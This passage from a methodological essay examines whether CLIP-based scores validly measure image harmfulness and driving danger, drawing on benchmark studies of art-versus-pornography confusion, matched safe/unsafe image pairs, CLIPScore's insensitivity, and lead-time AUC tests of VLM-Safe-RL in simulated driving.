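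Desai and colleagues found method variance on a large scale. They fitted a model that predicts the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a concept and whether they share a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model. Format was often the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. The study included no image classifiers, so treating CLIP as a shared format among them is an inference. However, Q16 and a CLIP-based reward have more in common than two multiple-choice tests do.

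A benchmark can also measure something other than what it is named for. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, asks questions about ambiguous situations where the right answer is that nobody can tell. Its accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, probably because a model can get such a question wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

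Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are bad. A concept can have several parts that need not go together. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs, and a baby can do well on one and badly on another. Similarly, NudeNet's count of visible body parts and Q16's rate of morally negative pictures could both be accurate. The two versions of SafeDiffusion-R1 would then differ in two respects, and which one is safer would depend on how much each respect matters.

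Human labels alone don't settle whether a score measures harm, because people label different things. Qu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP embeddings with their own labels. It reached an F1 of 0.859 on held-out images from their collection but only 0.365 on the Socio-Moral Image Database, the source of Q16's ratings. GPT-4V, an earlier vision-language model from OpenAI, scored 0.991 on a collection of nude and non-nude pictures and 0.532 on the moral ratings. A picture can violate a content policy without seeming immoral, or seem immoral without violating a policy. Even with one written policy, the researchers' own labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the 400 images with a plain choice between safe and unsafe, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic, of 0.786.

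When the construct is narrow, a small set of human labels can serve as the criterion. In *SHIFT*, two people recorded only whether a given object was present in each of 120 images per concept, without knowing which version of the generator had made it. Researchers could label exposed genitals or open wounds in the same way, using groups of images that share a prompt, and compare the labels with the reward.

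## Whether the score separates harm from what resembles it

A score that responds to blood can match people's judgments of violence, because blood and violence often occur together. The match can be close even if the score also rises for an operating theatre and stays low for a strangling. Premise 4 requires discriminant validity, which such a score lacks.

At least eight attributes could stand in for harmfulness in a picture: bare skin, blood, weapons as objects, dark or red colouring, an unpleasant mood, artistic style, poor image quality, and topic. A funeral has an unpleasant mood and harms nobody. A war memorial shares its topic with a massacre. Write f(x) for the score of an image, H for its harmfulness and A for one of these attributes. Premise 4 then requires, for every level h of harm and every value a of the attribute,

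$$E[f(x)\mid H=h,\,A=a]=E[f(x)\mid H=h]$$

To separate harm from blood, the score must have the same average for equally harmful images with and without blood. It may still correlate with blood across all images, because harmful images contain more of it. Which features merely resemble harm depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is only meant to detect nudity, exposed genitals are part of what it should measure, but a bare arm isn't.

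### Pairs that look alike

The most direct test uses matched pairs, in which two images share the suspect attribute and differ in harm.

| Pair | What they share | What separates them | Is it in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery and assault | A blade, blood, a body | Purpose and consent | Usually, because gowns, drapes and lamps give it away |
| Museum display and rally | The same hateful symbol | Whether someone is promoting the symbol | Often, from a glass case or a crowd, but not in a close-up |
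| Breastfeeding and pornography | A bare breast | What the people are doing, and why someone made or shared the picture | The activity is, the motive isn't |
| Kitchen knife and threat | A knife | A gesture towards someone, or a message sent with the picture | The gesture is, the message isn't |

If a picture doesn't show whether something is harmful or only resembles harm, a better encoder won't help an image-only score tell the two apart. When the picture does show the difference, the evidence often lies in how its parts relate, such as where a knife points. CLIP's cosine similarity captures these relations poorly. Koishigarina and colleagues found that it matches images to captions much as if both were unordered lists of concepts.

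CLIP might still pass an easy version of the surgery test. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes BagNet, an image classifier that sees only small patches, with little information about their arrangement, yet names the objects in photographs surprisingly well. A surgical lamp is a cue that such a classifier could use. A score that relied on lamps and gowns would separate most operations from most assaults, but it would fail on a stabbing in a hospital or a medic treating a wound in the street.

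These distinctions also appear in written safety policies. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) adopts one that forbids hateful content but permits educational material about discrimination and discussion of historical events. The policy also forbids visible genitals but permits artistic nudity.

### An easy test and a harder one

CLIP detects unsafe images very well when none of the safe images resemble them. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), the unsafe images were photographs of rifles, assault rifles and revolvers. The safe ones showed ten other things, including otters, koalas, fire engines and desktop computers. CLIP compared images with other images and scored 99.1 percent at detecting the unsafe ones. Because the test counts every gun as unsafe, CLIP can pass it by recognizing guns, without distinguishing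 a gun in a display case from one held to someone's head.

Helbling and colleagues built a harder test. They took images labeled unsafe, with written reasons for the label, and had GPT-4o write instructions for an image editor to remove only the unsafe feature. GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about what should and shouldn't have changed. This check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23 percent of the rest by eye, leaving 1,510 pairs of original and edited images.

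Eight vision-language models then judged each image against the policy. The best was right on 73.0 percent of the images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o was right on 63.1 percent and identified only 39.2 percent of the unsafe images. The most common error within a pair was to call both images safe. But accuracy on these pairs was only 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points lower than on ordinary images from the same source, so close resemblance explains a small part of these models' errors.

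The evidence on CLIP itself is less direct. Helbling and colleagues used the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5, one of the eight models, to measure cosines between image embeddings. Images in a pair were closer together than ordinary unsafe images were to their nearest safe neighbours, and LLaVA made more mistakes on the closer pairs. Closeness alone doesn't prevent a correct ranking, since Group Relative Policy Optimization magnifies small differences. But when images are this close, small changes in light and pose can obscure the effect of removing a weapon.

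The embeddings retain some of the information needed to separate harm from what resembles it. When Helbling and colleagues added the edited images to small training sets, simple classifiers built on CLIP and three other kinds of encoder got better at classifying new images. These classifiers learned from labelled examples which differences between embeddings matter, whereas an anchor text fixes the direction of comparison in advance.

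Helbling and colleagues didn't score their pairs against anchor texts, but a designer could easily do so and count how often the unsafe image gets the worse score. Every safe image in the set was made by editing, though, so a score that responds to traces of editing could pass. A second set of edits would guard against this by changing the lighting, the style or the colour of a wall while leaving the harm as it was. A good harm score should change much more for the first set of edits than for the second.

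### Nudes in art and nudes in pornography

Artistic nudes are the best-measured example of harmless content that resembles harmful content. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tests three classifiers that don't use CLIP and one method that does. The test images are 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored for nudity, 3,173 nudes from the WikiArt collection, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The paper counts all the art as safe and all the pornography as unsafe.

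| Method | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten anchor texts | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

The CLIP method used five texts for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity". It classified each image by a weighted vote over all ten texts, with weights given by each text's cosine similarity to the image. This is nearly the same as scoring the image along a safety direction. CLIP produced the fewest false alarms on both kinds of art, but it missed about 17 percent of the pornography, compared with 4 to 5 percent for NudeNet and OpenNSFW2.

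This is fairly good evidence that cosine similarity can separate two kinds of picture that both contain bare skin, if the designer writes anchors for both. *SafeDiffusion-R1* has no anchor for art. Its safe texts describe wholesome images and images without nudity, so its reward probably penalizes painted nudes as well as pornography. This is an inference from the wording of those texts, and nobody has tested it.

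Riccio and colleagues found that the pornography CLIP had classed as art contained no sexual intercourse and mostly showed female models in refined poses and lighting. CLIP had apparently classed these images as art because of their polished style, which is one of the confusions that premise 4 rules out.

Riccio and colleagues doubted that visual information is enough to tell art from pornography. Even after further training on the two larger sets, all three conventional classifiers passed only about 60 percent of the censored art. Riccio and colleagues credited CLIP's better result to text. But the ten texts were the same for every picture, so any difference between pictures' scores came from their pixels. Web captions had presumably taught CLIP which visual features go with the word "art". The score still cannot settle cases that depend on the maker's intention, and the dictionary definition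 of pornography that Riccio and colleagues quote depends on intention.

The error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by their content regardless of style, so in *UnsafeBench* a painted nude that passes the filter can count as a miss. Riccio and colleagues would consider the same result correct. A designer has to choose one of these policies before testing whether the score confuses art with pornography.

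Classifiers without CLIP can also mistake harmless content for harmful content. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) notes that NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for exposed breasts. Unlike CLIP's mistakes in the art study, which were about style, these are about shape.

### Symbols that need a context

Hateful symbols are the hardest of the four pairs for a score that depends on appearance. Many of the safe images in Qu and colleagues' hate category share a topic with the hateful ones. GPT-4V missed 14 percent of the hateful images, less than half as many as the CLIP-based Q16. But it flagged 42.5 percent of the safe images, two and a half times as many as Q16 did. Fifty-eight hateful images got past both models, including some with tattooed swastikas or antisemitic caricatures.

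GPT-4V had fewer misses and more false alarms, as one would expect if it reacted more strongly to the topic. Neither model comes close to distinguishing museum displays from rallies. Nobody sorted the false alarms into categories such as museum displays and news photographs, so the cause of each is unknown.

### Words inside the picture

Some pictures are harmful because of the words in them. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, used five image generators to produce pictures containing insults, slurs and sexual terms. They tested two of the CLIP-based classifiers from *UnsafeBench* on these pictures: Stable Diffusion's safety filter and the multi-headed classifier. As a third method, they extracted the words with text-recognition software and passed them to Detoxify, a classifier of toxic language.

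| Generator | Multi-headed classifier | Stable Diffusion's filter | Text recognition and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| SD3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The filter caught more than a quarter of the images from every generator, although its designers hadn't built it to recognize written words. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's ability to connect visual content with text. The filter still missed more than half the images from FLUX, which spells most accurately of the five generators. Detection was lower for most of the others, partly because they misspell words, and some of their images may contain no legible text. The table includes no harmless words, so it can't show how often the filter flags images of them.

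Whether words in an image are harmful can depend on the scene around them. "Yellow fever" on a hospital wall names a disease, but beside a picture of people from certain groups it can be a crude remark about sexual preference. A toxicity classifier that receives only the words can't tell these uses apart, even if the words were read correctly.

The problem extends to pictures with nothing offensive in them. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied "functional visual harm", which comes from what a picture enables. Examples are a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow, a forged record, and a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines. They wrote 669 requests for such pictures, and eleven current generators refused only 2.45 percent of them on average.

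They then tested safety detectors on 500 of the resulting images, all confirmed as harmful by people, and on 200 harmless images of the same visual forms. The two sets are matched as groups rather than image by image, so a detector has to distinguish, for example, forged certificates from honest ones. Given only the image, five dedicated detectors caught between 1.6 and 44.0 percent of the harmful images. One of them, ShieldGemma 2, flagged 5.6 percent of the harmful images and 5.5 percent of the harmless ones, so its output carried almost no information about harm. Another, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6 percent of the harmful images from the image alone and 43.0 percent when it was also given the prompt.

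The image often held enough information to identify the harm. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check separately for harmful content, real harm, visual support for that harm and any innocent context, it caught 90.8 percent of the harmful cases with no false alarms. That figure may overstate its accuracy, since GPT-5.4 also helped write the requests, and the checks follow the same list of harmful functions. The study did not test a CLIP score. One would probably do poorly, because a forged bank record and a real one both match the words "a bank record", and neither matches an anchor such as "a violent scene".

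### Why a steady CLIPScore is weak evidence

Confusing harm with what resembles it can also suppress harmless images. For example, a generator that learns to avoid blood may stop drawing surgery. Developers therefore report a utility measure alongside the safety measure, usually CLIPScore, which is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of harmless prompts and those of the images made from them. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve safety methods, eleven of which had been reported with CLIPScore.

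Such claims were checked with TIFA, which breaks a prompt into questions, such as whether there is a dog and whether it is purple. A vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. DES, a safety method, retrains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The retrained model's CLIPScore fell only from 26.5 to 25.5, and its Fréchet Inception Distance improved. Its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6. On food questions it fell from 84.1 to 71.1, but on questions about spatial relations it fell only 1.2 points.

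Yousaf and colleagues also computed CLIPScore separately for each category of TIFA prompts. It was near 0.30 in every category, including both food and the categories that had lost little. They take this as a sign that CLIPScore misses the damage. But the comparison is incomplete because they don't report CLIPScore by category for the original model. If food had started at 0.33 and the other categories at 0.30, CLIPScore would have registered a fall in food that the later scores alone don't show.

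Their results for whole methods make the case better. The CLIPScores here are evidently cosines multiplied by 100.

| Model | CLIPScore | TIFA, all | TIFA, food | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 60.8 |
| SLD | 25.5 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 58.4 |
| DES | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 56.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.9 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| MACE | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |

SLD and DES have the same CLIPScore, but DES does 11 points worse on food. AdvUnlearn and MACE differ by 0.1 in CLIPScore but by 18 points on GenEval, which tests whether images show the requested objects and colours. When a prompt named two objects, AdvUnlearn drew both correctly 20.5 percent of the time and MACE 8.8 percent.

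However, CLIPScore ranks the ten models that Yousaf and colleagues compared in the same order as the overall TIFA score, except that it ties SLD and DES. Its scale is very compressed. SLD and DES each lost one point on CLIPScore, but they lost 2.4 and 4.7 points on TIFA. A drop in CLIPScore that looks like rounding error can therefore mean that the generator's images fail one more TIFA question in every twenty or forty.

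An earlier paper, *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It scored real photographs and images from GLIDE, an early image generator, against the Winoground captions, whose meaning depends on word order. CLIPScore gave both sets 21.5, while TIFA gave the photographs 66.8 and the GLIDE images 51.1. On simpler captions, CLIPScore scored the photographs higher, at 30.6 to 28.9.

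Ross and colleagues found that TIFA probably relies on shortcuts, including the answering model's tendency to say yes, and random guessing scores about 43. But a bias toward yes would tend to hide missing objects, so it can't easily explain a fall in the score. The size of the damage is uncertain, but there is much less doubt that damage occurred.

The choice of prompts matters as much as coarseness. Suppose one benign prompt in a hundred concerns surgery, breastfeeding or another harmless subject that resembles harmful content, and training ruins all of these images, so that their cosine drops from 0.30 to 0.15. The overall average falls by 0.0015, which no one would notice, although the generator has lost the subjects that a reward would penalize if it failed to separate them from harmful ones.

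In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on about eight million images, with and without the 96,000 that a safety model had flagged. Removing the flagged images did not measurably worsen Fréchet Inception Distance, CLIPScore or ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference. They computed all three on 30,000 images generated from COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes. The flagged categories included weapons, disasters and emergencies, and these averages can hardly show whether the filtered model could still draw a fire crew at work.

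When a generator is trained on a CLIP reward, its CLIPScore is also subject to method variance, because training and evaluation use the same kind of measure. *SafeDiffusion-R1* rewards the cosine similarity between harmless prompts and their images, so a steady or rising CLIPScore is largely what it was trained to produce. Its gain on GenEval is better evidence that it kept its general ability, but GenEval also lacks prompts for harmless subjects that resemble harmful ones, such as surgeons. To show that a safety method preserved the ability to generate such subjects, a developer would need prompts that ask for them and questions about what the resulting images contain.

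### When a substitute is good enough

Defenders of these scores can reply that an attribute correlated with harm is a useful cue. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ordinary images are violent, and blood appears in 12 of those 20 and in 10 of the other 980. A detector that detects only blood would flag 22 images, of which 12, or 55 percent, would be violent, compared with 2 percent of images picked at random. This is a large gain when choosing which images a moderator should look at first, and the moderator can dismiss the ten false alarms.

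The reply is right for that use, and it explains how a score can agree well with human labels while failing on matched pairs. But it depends on the mix of images. On a medical site, most of the blood comes from treatment, so the same detector would mostly flag images of medical care. The cue also stops being useful when one prompt fixes the level of harm and only the cue varies, which is the comparison that Group Relative Policy Optimization makes. Training then favours images without blood, whether the prompt asks for a surgeon at work, where all the images are harmless, or for a man beating another man, where all of them may be violent.

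## Whether a danger score predicts danger in simulated driving

Unlike studies of harmful images, simulated driving has a criterion that nobody disputes. The simulator records every step at which the car touches a barrier or another vehicle, so researchers can check whether a danger score rises before a collision. This tests the score's predictive validity, meaning its agreement with a criterion observed later. Premise 5 requires predictive validity of any score used as a forecast.

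A danger score can detect collisions without predicting them. Suppose the similarity between camera frames and the phrase "a car hitting a barrier" rises sharply only when the barrier fills the picture. The score could then identify every frame of contact but rise too late for the car to brake.

To test prediction, a researcher picks a horizon of K steps and leaves out every step at which the car is already in contact. The remaining steps fall into two groups, those that contact follows within K steps and the rest. Write $s_t$ for the score at a random step from the first group and $s_u$ for the score at a random step from the second. Ignoring ties, the usual measure is

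$$\text{AUC}_K=P(s_t>s_u)$$

AUC (area under the curve) is 1 for a perfect warning and 0.5 for guessing. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to be lower before a collision.

The comparison must exclude steps where the car is already in contact, because contact can last for many steps. If a car scrapes along a barrier for 50 steps, there are 50 steps at which contact occurs one step later, and at 49 of them the car is already touching the barrier. If those 49 steps were included, a score that only detects current contact would appear to predict future contact very well.

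### One method, two opposite findings

The most direct test concerns VLM-Safe-RL, a method that Tetteh and Fleming of Iowa State University described in two papers in 2026. *Seeing Before Colliding*, published in June, reported that an unmodified CLIP model can detect danger before a collision. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, published in September, tested that claim and found no evidence for it.

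VLM-Safe-RL uses constrained reinforcement learning, in which a car should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost within a budget. On FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack, each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. A multiplier, λ, sets how heavily training penalizes cost. After every epoch of 20,000 steps, the program compares the average cost with the budget and adjusts λ. The cost doesn't rise as the car approaches a barrier, so Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP to provide a warning.

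CLIP compares images of the scene with four texts about good driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". In June, Tetteh and Fleming explained that they chose "about to crash" over "has crashed" so that the score would rise before contact. But CLIP processes one still frame at a time, and nothing in its training recorded what happened after a photograph was taken. The method also averages the "about to crash" text with one about a collision in progress and one about driving in the wrong direction, so even with a perfect encoder, the score would mix warnings of a crash with descriptions of what is already happening.

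Write $u^+$ and $u^-$ for the image's average cosines with the good-driving and danger texts. The method rescales both to run from 0 to 1:

$$r=\frac{u^++1}{2},\qquad c=\frac{u^-+1}{2}$$

The two scores are used separately here, whereas *VLM-RL* subtracts one cosine from the other. The good-driving score r adds a bonus of 0.1κr to the reward at each step. The danger score c enters the multiplier, and the danger texts also affect the size of the bonus through κ.

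The factor κ is a "confidence gate" between 0 and 1, computed from the margin $m=u^+-u^-$:

$$\kappa=\big|2\sigma\big(a(m-m_0)\big)-1\big|$$

Here σ is the logistic function, a sets the steepness, and $m_0$ is the centre. The gate is 0 at the centre and approaches 1 as the margin moves away from it in either direction. By default $m_0$ is 0, but in a calibrated version that Tetteh and Fleming used on FormulaOne, it is the median margin over 500 frames from a car driving at random.

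### Why the multiplier couldn't carry a warning

The multiplier rises when the following quantity is positive and falls when it is negative, apart from some momentum in the optimizer:

$$g=(\bar J-d)+\eta\,(\bar c-\tau)$$

$\bar J$ is the average cost per episode, d is the budget of 25, $\bar c$ is the average danger score over the epoch, τ is a "danger threshold" of 0.5, and η is 0.01.

The danger score's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0. CLIP's image-text cosines are almost always positive, so every ordinary frame exceeds the threshold. Over 179,672 steps on FormulaOne, the danger score averaged 0.626, with a standard deviation of 0.0065 and a minimum of 0.594. When the average score is 0.624, a typical value, the CLIP term adds about 0.0012 to g, which has the same effect as lowering the budget from 25 to 24.9988. The typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2, about 12,000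 times the size of the CLIP term.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming presented a plot in which λ rose faster with the CLIP term than without it, and attributed the difference to anticipation. In September, they recalculated the updates from their training logs without the term, which changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. No score could have had much more effect with these settings, because c lies between 0 and 1 and so the term can never exceed 0.005.

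A larger η would make the term matter, but it still wouldn't provide a warning, because the average over an epoch discards the order of events. A perfect score might equal 1 during the 20 steps before each collision and 0 at all other times. With ten collisions in an epoch of 20,000 steps, its average would be 200/20,000, or 0.01. A useless score that equals 1 only during the 20 steps after each collision would give the multiplier the same 0.01, and in both cases the multiplier would receive it only after the epoch ended.

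An average could still be useful if the score also rose during near misses. An epoch with many near misses and few collisions would then raise λ before collisions became frequent. The average would measure how risky the driving is in general, which the cost alone measures poorly, but it wouldn't identify the moments when the car should brake.

The reward bonus does act at each step, so it could carry a warning if CLIP's scores contained one.

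### What AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78 measured

The June argument that the danger score anticipates danger rested partly on a plot of one drive, in which the score rose several steps before the cost did. A constantly fluctuating score will sometimes rise before a collision by chance, so a single drive can't establish a pattern. In another example, an episode without a collision, the score fell from 0.636 to about 0.625 as the car left an obstacle behind.

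The seemingly stronger evidence came from a test of the calibrated gate on 50,000 frames from two FormulaOne tracks. Tetteh and Fleming called the gate a "danger predictor", but the test measured how well it detected current danger, because they labelled a frame as dangerous if the car was in contact in that same frame. The gate reached an AUC of 0.82 on the easier track, L1, and 0.78 on the harder one, L2.

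The two figures are hard to interpret even as evidence of detection. According to the September paper, Tetteh and Fleming had fitted the gate's centre and steepness to the same frames they tested it on. With the default settings, the AUCs were 0.13 and 0.34. The June paper describes these as near chance, but an AUC of 0.13 means a contact frame received the lower value in 87 percent of comparisons.

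Calibration reversed the ranking because the gate value depends on the absolute difference between the margin and a centre. Contact frames had unusually small margins, with a median of 0.0115 on L1 compared with 0.0225 for other frames. With the centre at 0, small margins give low gate values. Calibration moves the centre to the middle of the distribution, so unusually small and unusually large margins both give high values.

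On L1, a simple rule that treats smaller margins as more dangerous detects contact with an AUC of 0.87, better than the calibrated gate. This is fair evidence that the contrast between the two sets of texts responds to a collision in progress. However, the gate multiplies a bonus for apparently good driving, so if the gate is higher during contact, the calibrated method probably rewarded the car more while touching a barrier than while driving freely.

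### The lead-time test

In September, Tetteh and Fleming ran the test needed to check the claim. They recorded 180 episodes from each of two sets of cars on L2, one trained without CLIP and one trained with the calibrated method. They left out contact steps and used six horizons from 1 to 40 steps (0.04 to 1.6 seconds). They tested the gate, the danger score, the good-driving score and the margin, each in raw form and standardized within its episode, which gave 96 AUCs.

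| Signal | Raw | Standardized within the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Danger score | 0.199 to 0.452 | 0.348 to 0.462 |
| Good-driving score | 0.149 to 0.398 | 0.322 to 0.465 |
| Gate | 0.172 to 0.320 | 0.371 to 0.497 |
| Margin | 0.173 to 0.320 | 0.356 to 0.493 |
| Number of steps since the start | 0.512 to 0.614 | 0.512 to 0.614 |

All 96 values lie between 0.149 and 0.497. The last row is a control. Collisions tend to happen late in an episode, so elapsed time predicts them slightly better than chance.

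The result is clearest for the danger score. Similarity to "about to crash" and the other danger texts was lower on average before collisions, though it would rise if it anticipated them. Its correlation with cost also hardly changed with timing. For the cars trained without CLIP, the correlation stayed between −0.359 and −0.349 when Tetteh and Fleming compared the score with the cost at any point from 10 steps earlier to 20 steps later. If the score warned of collisions, the correlation would peak at some delay. Because it barely varied, the score probably follows something that changes slowly, such as which part of the track the car is on.

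The evidence is less decisive for the good-driving score and the margin, because both should fall before a collision. When they are reversed, so that lower values predict a collision, the standardized margin has AUCs of 0.507 to 0.644, and the good-driving score reaches 0.678. Tetteh and Fleming noted that 66 of the 96 reversed values exceed the control. They had set a standard in advance, an AUC of at least 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps, but it was for the gate, which reached at most 0.581 in reverse. Both cosines fell before contact, possibly because a view dominated by a barrier matches any sentence about a racecar less well. That would be a weak cue to an obstacle close ahead, and it would not require any understanding of "about to crash".

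These results come from one track and cars that drove badly. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure lead time on MetaDrive, the traffic simulator where they got their best safety result.

### What one frame leaves out

A danger score computed from a single frame is also limited by missing context, as harm scores are, because the frame may not show how fast the car is moving. A car 10 metres from a barrier would reach it in five seconds at 2 metres per second and in half a second at 20. The two frames can look identical, and would then get the same score.

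In *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model receives a front-camera image and the car's speed, then writes out its reasoning and a safety score between 0 and 1. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, learns to predict those scores along imagined futures. The vision-language model therefore only has to recognize a dangerous situation, while the world model predicts whether one is coming. This is more plausible than using a single cosine similarity for both tasks, but it adds another component that needs testing. The paper reports safety gains in simulation, but these are results for the whole system and don't by themselves validate the score.

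### The catastrophe rates

VLM-Safe-RL changed how cars drove on MetaDrive, but the direction of the change depended on the setting. The Easy, Medium and Hard settings have maps of 3, 5 and 7 blocks, with increasingly dense traffic. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a "catastrophe", defined as a total cost above 100 (four times the budget). The baseline uses the same kind of constrained training without CLIP.

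| Setting | June: baseline | June: with CLIP | September: baseline | September: with CLIP | September: 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

In June, the improvement was on Medium. Tetteh and Fleming argued that merging traffic there gave CLIP several steps of warning, while traffic on Easy was too sparse and junctions on Hard hid other vehicles until it was too late. In September, the only improvement was on Hard, where they had argued that CLIP could not give a warning in time. Their explanation fitted the June results well, but it had not been tested on any others.

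The Medium result was also less certain than it looked. The June paper gives an interval of −26 to −5 points, based on 100 episodes per method, but those episodes came from only five cars trained with each method. The baseline cars' catastrophe rates ranged from 15 to 60 percent. Episodes driven by the same car aren't independent evidence about a training method, so in September Tetteh and Fleming calculated the intervals by resampling whole training runs.

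They also withdrew the claim that the test roads were new to the cars. MetaDrive picks a road by dividing the requested road number by the size of its collection and taking the remainder. The June paper describes enlarging the collection from 100 to 10,000 roads to keep the test roads separate. But the test numbers started at 10,000, which leaves a remainder of 0 with either collection size, so the tests still used roads from the training collection.

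The September comparison had ten training runs per method on Hard, and the CLIP version did better in nine of the ten matched pairs. On Easy it had only three runs per method, and the CLIP version did worse in all three pairs. That harm is less certain than its interval suggests, because with so few runs even a complete separation between two groups would arise by chance one time in twenty. In a third simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, the catastrophe rate was 13.2 percent without CLIP and 12.7 percent with it.

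### Other ways to have fewer crashes

A car can avoid collisions by driving less. On Hard, 28.6 percent of the CLIP version's episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2 percent for the baseline. The car seems to have hardly moved in these episodes, most of which came from two of the ten training runs. Average reward without the CLIP bonus also improved, from −653 to −468, but this doesn't rule out passivity, because a parked car would beat both averages with a reward near zero.

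The bonus might even have encouraged this. In sample videos from Hard, the gate was almost fully open, with a median between 0.90 and 0.98, and the good-driving score varies little. The bonus was therefore nearly constant, at about 0.06 per step. If reaching the destination ends an episode early, such a bonus rewards a car for taking longer to arrive, whatever the images show. This conjecture could be tested by giving a constant bonus of the same size, which the study did not do.

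Changing the texts made little difference on Hard. The catastrophe rate was 19.4 percent with the original eight texts. It was 22.2 percent when Tetteh and Fleming replaced them with two general ones, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", and 20.4 percent with a third set. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on a text about an approaching crash.

Chance may also account for part of it. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second group of five cars on Hard with what turned out to be the same settings. That group's catastrophe rate was 27.6 percent, only 4 points below the baseline.

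The link between cost and activity is clearer in FormulaOne. The track has seven stages, and no car completed one in 1,000 test episodes. Across six training methods, average cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.978. Much of that correlation came from the two methods whose cars drove furthest and crashed most. The other four had similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't fully explain cost.

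On FormulaOne, the full method's apparent progress on the track came almost entirely from the CLIP bonus included in its return. The return was 31.8 with the bonus, but the same cars earned only 0.06 without it in testing. For the version without a gate, the bonus made up 63.5 of the 63.8 points. The June paper had relied on the "substantive" return of 31.8 to rule out passivity, because the full method earned it while staying within its budget and other constrained methods earned almost nothing.

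The choice of baseline could also change whether the calibrated method looked safer. On L2, its catastrophe rate was 8.0 percent. A baseline with closely matched settings but only two training runs had a rate of 2.5 percent, and another with different settings and three runs had a rate of 18.3 percent.

### From a better outcome to a valid score

The argument from outcomes is that cars trained on the score crash less, so the score must measure danger. Bayes' rule shows how much support an improvement gives:

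$$\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{improvement})}{P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{improvement})}=\frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})}\times\frac{P(\text{improvement}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{improvement}\mid\text{invalid})}$$

If a constant reward, more cautious driving or an unusually bad set of baseline runs would produce the same improvement about as often, the last fraction is close to 1 and the improvement is hardly evidence. The same applies to image generators, where the negative-only reward that Kumar and colleagues tried almost eliminated nudity by turning pictures into blurs.

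A bad outcome is equally weak evidence that a score is inaccurate. The higher catastrophe rate on Easy doesn't show that CLIP misjudged the scenes, because training can fail to make good use of an accurate score. The multiplier would have caused that failure even with a perfect score.

Even a developer who only wants safer cars needs to know the reason for an improvement, because the improvement isn't reliable. The same method more than doubled the catastrophe rate on Easy, and Tetteh and Fleming could not explain why. Without knowing what the score responds to, nobody can tell in advance whether the method will make driving on a new road safer or more dangerous.

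A researcher can also test the score separately before training anything, because the lead-time test needs only recorded drives and the simulator's collision log. One could train a second group of cars on the same scores in shuffled order to find out whether the scores' timing contributes to an improvement. The shuffled scores would have the same average and spread but would be unrelated to what the car was about to hit.

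## Whether the score means the same for different demographic groups

Premise 6 requires measurement invariance, which means that equally harmful images should get the same expected score regardless of the demographic group of the people shown. If a nudity score is slightly too high for every picture of a woman, a filter that uses it will block more harmless pictures of women than of men. A generator trained to lower that score may also learn to draw fewer women.

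### Equal scores for equal harm

Write f(x) for the score of an image, H for its harmfulness and G for the group that the person shown belongs to. Measurement invariance requires, for every level of harm h and every group g,

$$E[f(x)\mid H=h,\,G=g]=E[f(x)\mid H=h]$$

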